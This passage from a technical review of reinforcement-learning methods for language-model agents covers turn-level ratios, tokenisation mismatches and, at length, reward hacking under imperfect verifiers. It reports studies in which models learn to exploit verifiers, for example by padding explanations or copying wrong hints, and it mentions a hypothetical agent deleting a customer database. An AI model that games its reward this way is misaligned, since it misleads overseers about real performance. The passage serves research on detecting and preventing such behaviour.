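MPO gives each turn a shared advantage, adjusts it for individual tokens without changing the turn's average, and weights and clips each token by the ratio for its complete turn. The paper tested it on Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt, on two search benchmarks and one of automation tasks:

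| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | 30B | GAIA, 4B | 30B | Automation Bench, 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 41.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 35.7 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| MPO with token ratios | 45.7 | 48.3 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| MPO | 48.1 | 50.3 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 13.3 | 15.0 |

Turn-level ratios raised scores by 0.9 to 3.1 points over token-level ratios in these columns, and they also did better on every other measure in the paper. MPO's credit assignment seems to matter more. Removing its per-token adjustment lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 48.1 to 41.8.

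The size of the effect is uncertain. The ablations used one training run per setting, and each score comes from the run's best checkpoint. Changing λ from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.7 points, nearly as much as switching to token-level ratios did.

Li and colleagues use a different turn-level ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios in the turn, much as GSPO does for whole responses. In their search task, this ratio made PPO's gradients smaller by several orders of magnitude, but performance still dropped sharply at times. They therefore also measured the size of the gradient that clipping removes and, when it was above 1, divided the whole update by that size. In results averaged over three runs, PPO with both changes remained stable on two question-answering datasets where the standard version collapsed.

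The second rule may matter more, because the GRPO version of the method, which uses that rule with ordinary token-level ratios, was also stable. That version averaged 55.3 percent on five medical benchmarks, compared with 53.9 percent for the PPO version with turn-level ratios and 51.6 percent for GSPO.

### Training on tokens the model never wrote

All these ratios assume that the trainer scores the same tokens that the model generated, but an agent's harness can change those tokens without raising an error. In the set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, the harness stores each of the model's messages as text, then converts the whole conversation back into tokens before the next turn. The new tokens can differ from the original ones because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as "h" and "aving", and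 the conversion produces "hav" and "ing". The template that formats the conversation may also delete earlier reasoning, and the spacing in a tool call may change.

If the trainer uses the converted text, it updates the model on "a trajectory that never occurred", in the words of *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software. Clipping does not catch the problem if the trainer also recomputes the old probabilities from the converted text, because every ratio then starts at 1.

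*T1* repairs this by saving the tokens as the model generates them and training on those, a method known as token-in, token-out. At the start of each turn, the software checks whether the saved tokens match the beginning of the new prompt. If they do, it appends only the new part, such as the tool output, and excludes it from the loss. If only a few tokens at the end of the earlier prompt or response differ, it trims them. If the text matches but the tokens do not, it keeps the saved tokens.

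Yang and colleagues audited 1,402 training samples and found that none of the tokens contributing to the loss had been converted. The average difference in log-probability between generation and training fell from 0.021 to 0.013. They introduced routing replay at the same time, so it is unknown how much of this drop came from the token repair.

Keeping the saved tokens can create a smaller mismatch, as He and colleagues point out. If the model read "hav" and "ing" in the prompt for its next turn, but the trainer puts "h" and "aving" there, the trainer computes the next turn's probabilities in a context the model never saw. The audit in *T1* does not rule this out, because it checks only the tokens in the loss, not the context before them. *Miles v0.1* describes a server that controls the conversion and stores the tokens after each turn. This can create a different problem at deployment, because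 a difference as small as a missing newline between the training format and the production template can significantly degrade the model, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

He and colleagues instead start a new training sample whenever the tokens do not match. In their coding runs, these mismatches and other interruptions, such as context summaries, split each rollout into 2.4 samples on average. Splitting can distort GRPO's baseline. If a successful rollout becomes three samples and a failed one remains whole, averaging over samples gives a baseline of 0.75 instead of 0.5. They therefore recommend averaging over rollouts.

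It is less clear how much the choice of tokens matters. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) split some tokens in two without changing the text. In a small model learning addition, splitting 4 percent of tokens moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the entire batch, but real conversions changed at most 0.08 percent of tokens in their tests. They also ran 18 pairs of training runs on GSM8K, splitting 10 percent of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, but its average lead was 1.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

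These tests cover only conversions that preserve the text, so they probably understate the problem for agents. When Dong and Qin converted nine tool calls to structured data and back, the text changed every time.

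## Does a guaranteed rise in reward mean better behaviour?

Every improvement bound concerns J, the expected value of the score that the training program computes. The proofs hold whatever that score is meant to measure. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, a guarantee that J will not fall means only that the verifier will not accept fewer responses on average.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let p_G be the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Measured reward is p_G + p_H, so

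change in true success = change in measured reward − change in p_H.

True success falls whenever accepted errors grow by more than measured reward does. Reward hacking is training that raises the score while performance on the intended task gets worse.

### An example with three responses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens under exact gradient ascent (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The simplest case is a prompt with three possible responses: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts and a wrong one that it rejects. The policy has one adjustable raw score for each response and converts these scores into probabilities.

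The two accepted responses have the same advantage, but the policy writes the more probable one more often, so training reinforces it more. If the accepted error starts out more probable than the correct response, its lead therefore grows:

| | Correct | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| After one step with learning rate 1 | 0.097 | 0.675 | 0.228 | 0.772 |
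| After many tiny steps instead | 0.040 | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

True success falls from 10 to 4 percent, although measured reward rises at every step, as the theorem guarantees. This happens even with exact advantages and steps as small as we like.

Training does not always increase accepted errors at the expense of correct responses. In a model whose responses share parameters, the outcome also depends on whether changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. Moya and colleagues simulated eight prompts with exact gradients, starting from an acceptance rate of two thirds. When 10 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, true success and measured reward rose together. At 30 percent, true success rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

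The result also depends on how the algorithm optimises. The exact maximiser of reward minus a KL penalty leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged. In the example, the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors would stay at 1 to 6, and the true success rate would rise from 0.10 towards 0.14. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this as their baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*. At the exact optimum, the share of accepted responses that are wrong equals the reference model's share, whatever the penalty coefficient β, so a stronger penalty would reduce correct responses and accepted errors in the same proportion.

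### How little KL a bad habit costs

Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in a fraction a of its responses, and training raises that fraction to b. The cheapest way to do so scales the probability of every response with the behaviour by one factor and of every other response by another. The cost per response is

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

For a behaviour that starts at one response in a million, this gives the following costs in nats, the unit of KL with natural logarithms:

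| New frequency | KL per response | KL per token over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 0.00000009 |
| 1 percent | 0.082 | 0.00002 |
| 50 percent | 6.2 | 0.0015 |
| Every response | 13.8 | 0.0034 |

A habit can thus grow from one in a million responses to 1 percent, a 10,000-fold increase, with a KL divergence of less than a tenth of a nat. In the order that trust regions usually use, KL(π_old ‖ π_θ), the same change measures only 0.01 nats. An average limit of 0.001 nats per token, a setting that worked in the Trust Region Masking experiments, allows 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens. In principle, a single update within that limit could raise the habit from one in a million to 98 percent of responses.

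A penalty in the objective prevents the habit only if it outweighs the reward gained. On a prompt that the model otherwise always fails, a habit that the verifier always wrongly accepts raises expected reward by almost 1 and adds a penalty of 13.8β. Making the habit universal therefore increases the objective whenever β is below about 0.072. The original GRPO coefficient was 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.001. Raising β above 0.072 would also block a correct method that is equally rare under the reference model, because the penalty is the same for both.

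### Rare and costly episodes

Expected reward is a poor guide to rare but severe harms. Suppose an update raises a coding agent's success rate from 0.90 to 0.91 and raises its chance of deleting a customer's database from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the verifier scores a deletion zero, like any other failure, J rises by 0.01. But if one deletion does as much harm as 1,000 completed tasks do good, the expected harm rises by about 0.1, ten times the gain.

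This change in the deletion rate produces a KL divergence of at least 0.00036 nats, which would be hard to notice. Testing might also miss the change, since there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 test episodes would include no deletions.

### What a KL limit does protect

The same arithmetic also gives some protection. If the KL from the reference model really is 0.082 nats, a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses can appear in at most 1 percent of the trained model's. The drift bound also limits how far true success can fall, even though training never measures true success.

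For exact gradient ascent that starts at the reference model, Moya and colleagues tighten the earlier KL bound from 1/β to (1 − initial acceptance)/β. With an initial acceptance of 0.7, guaranteeing that p_H changes by at most 0.1 would still require a β of 15. The guarantee only limits change from the reference model, so if the reference model exploits the verifier in 60 percent of its responses, a policy close to it will do so about as often.

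Much of the worry about KL budgets comes from work on learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained against an imitation of a "gold" reward model and found that stronger optimisation did more harm to the gold score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then greatly raise its measured reward by moving a tiny amount of probability to outputs with enormous errors, while barely increasing the KL divergence.

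That result does not carry over directly to a score between 0 and 1, because moving 1 percent of the probability can raise such a score by at most 0.01. A large false gain in measured reward therefore requires a large change in behaviour. But this bound does not limit real-world harm, as the example of the deleted database shows.

### Random verifier errors

Whether a verifier makes random or systematic errors matters more than its overall error rate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study random ones. Their verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, whatever the response says. If true success on a prompt is p, measured reward is

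ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, raising true success from 0.5 to 0.6 raises measured reward from 0.45 to 0.52. Measured reward rises less than true success, but it moves in the same direction because no response can exploit random errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove an improvement bound for true success in this setting. For the update above, with a total variation distance of 0.1 between the old and new response distributions, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.059. The corresponding bound without noise can never guarantee a gain. Noise helps only because it shrinks GRPO's standardised surrogate, which otherwise overstates the true gain. Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true gain from the measured gain without a bound.

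Their method subtracts ρ⁺ from each score and divides by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which makes the average corrected score equal the true reward. They trained small models on GSM8K with simulated errors and with off-the-shelf reward models as verifiers. With one of these reward models, the correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.5 to 59.2 percent.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from removing bias. Most of the experiments, including this one, used Dr. GRPO with the same estimated error rates for every prompt. Subtracting the group mean then cancels ρ⁺, and the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant. Apart from the size of the gradient, this is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient β, from 0.01 to 0.007 at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. None of the experiments varied β separately, so they cannot separate the effect of better rewards from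 that of a weaker penalty.

Chance may also explain part of the gain. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that in standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the score correction completely. Yet two runs that differed only in this correction ended 3.7 points apart, at 76.5 and 72.8 percent.

Their shorter runs on clipping suggest that a moderate trust region helps against random errors. Without the correction, ordinary PPO clipping raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points over no clipping at three noise levels. A tighter clipping range of 0.9 to 1.15 did worse than no clipping at each of those noise levels.

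### Systematic verifier errors

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task to measure this exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so software can compute every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The true reward combines how many of the cited features matter with how completely the explanation covers one of these sets.

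The model was trained for 150 steps with group-relative advantages, using either the exact verifier or one of seven kinds of degraded verifier. The exact verifier also scored every rollout. The table gives the true reward on 96 held-out cases, where the model scored 0.731 before this training. Two of the table's numbers are from two seeds.

| Verifier used for training | True reward after training |
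|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the explanation omits relevant features | 0.692 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.05 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.15 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
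| Uses an outdated access-control program | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

The second and third verifiers do not penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one of the two runs with the second verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. In the other run, the verifier's score on the held-out cases reached 0.940, while the true reward was 0.667.

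The verifier that checked only the decision word failed differently, by giving almost every response full marks. All the advantages were therefore zero in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model had little to learn from. The outdated program often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and group-relative training depends on that ranking.

The direction of these results is better established than their size. In ten comparisons with other software, models and settings, the second verifier always did worse than the exact one, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues did not vary a KL penalty, so their results do not show how strong one should be.

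Li and colleagues show that a verifier's error rate does not determine whether hacking grows. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, where they could compute the probability of every possible answer. Each problem's verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for all 64.

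Before training, 12.8 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but rose to 16.0 percent when the problems shared one. Updates to the shared parameters reinforce one another when many problems reward the same wrong answer, but if only one problem rewards it, updates from the others make it less likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

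These runs had no KL penalty, but they show that step size matters. At a learning rate of 0.001, the hacked share with one shared error rose by 0.03 on average, which is within the margin of error. At 0.003 it rose by 0.60 and increased for all ten seeds. Measured reward was almost the same at both rates. Smaller updates can therefore reduce hacking without lowering measured reward, at least in a model with about 100,000 parameters. The three-response example shows that they do not always prevent it.

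Moya and colleagues found a much more complete failure with GRPO. Their half-billion-parameter model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, and earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint in some cases. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the true success rate had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The KL coefficient was zero throughout, so it remains unknown whether a KL penalty would have prevented this.

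### KL penalties, gradient regularisation and better verifiers

Gradient regularisation is an alternative to the KL penalty that Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2026. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the objective:

J(π_θ) − γ ‖∇J(π_θ)‖².

Gradient regularisation favours policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. Moya and colleagues report that Ackermann's group links such flat regions to more accurate rewards, but the proof assumes continuous actions, a Gaussian policy and a true reward that varies smoothly. Text with answers that are either right or wrong does not fit these assumptions. For instance, if a verifier accepts every answer, the gradient is zero and the regulariser has no effect, no matter how many answers are wrong.

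Moya and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to both KL penalties and gradient regularisation. Swapping the labels in any training run, so that the accepted errors count as correct and the correct responses count as errors, does not change the reward the verifier gives each response. Training therefore makes the same updates and leaves the same record. A method that uses only this record cannot distinguish the two labellings, so if it reduces errors under one, it reduces correct responses under the other. Both methods can still work on particular tasks, and Moya and colleagues accept that gradient regularisation did in Ackermann's experiments. But neither can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct responses.

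In their own simulation with a small neural network, gradient regularisation did not stop accepted errors from becoming more common. It did not include a KL penalty, so it does not show which of the two methods works better.

Checking some answers with a more reliable method supplies the missing information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a random sample of accepted responses and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely:

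| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted response | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter took only about 72 checks per run. But the audits were always right and the task had one obvious shortcut, so real tasks would probably need more checks and still leave some errors.

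In these studies, the evidence is stronger for better verifiers than for either regulariser, because the audit experiment and Arunkumar and colleagues' comparison both changed the feedback while keeping the underlying training method the same. None of the four studies varied only the KL coefficient.

Verifier repairs that remove the same number of errors can also differ in how much they help. Li and colleagues compared such repairs and found differences of up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. They recommend looking first for wrong answers that the verifier accepts and that the model already gives on many prompts.
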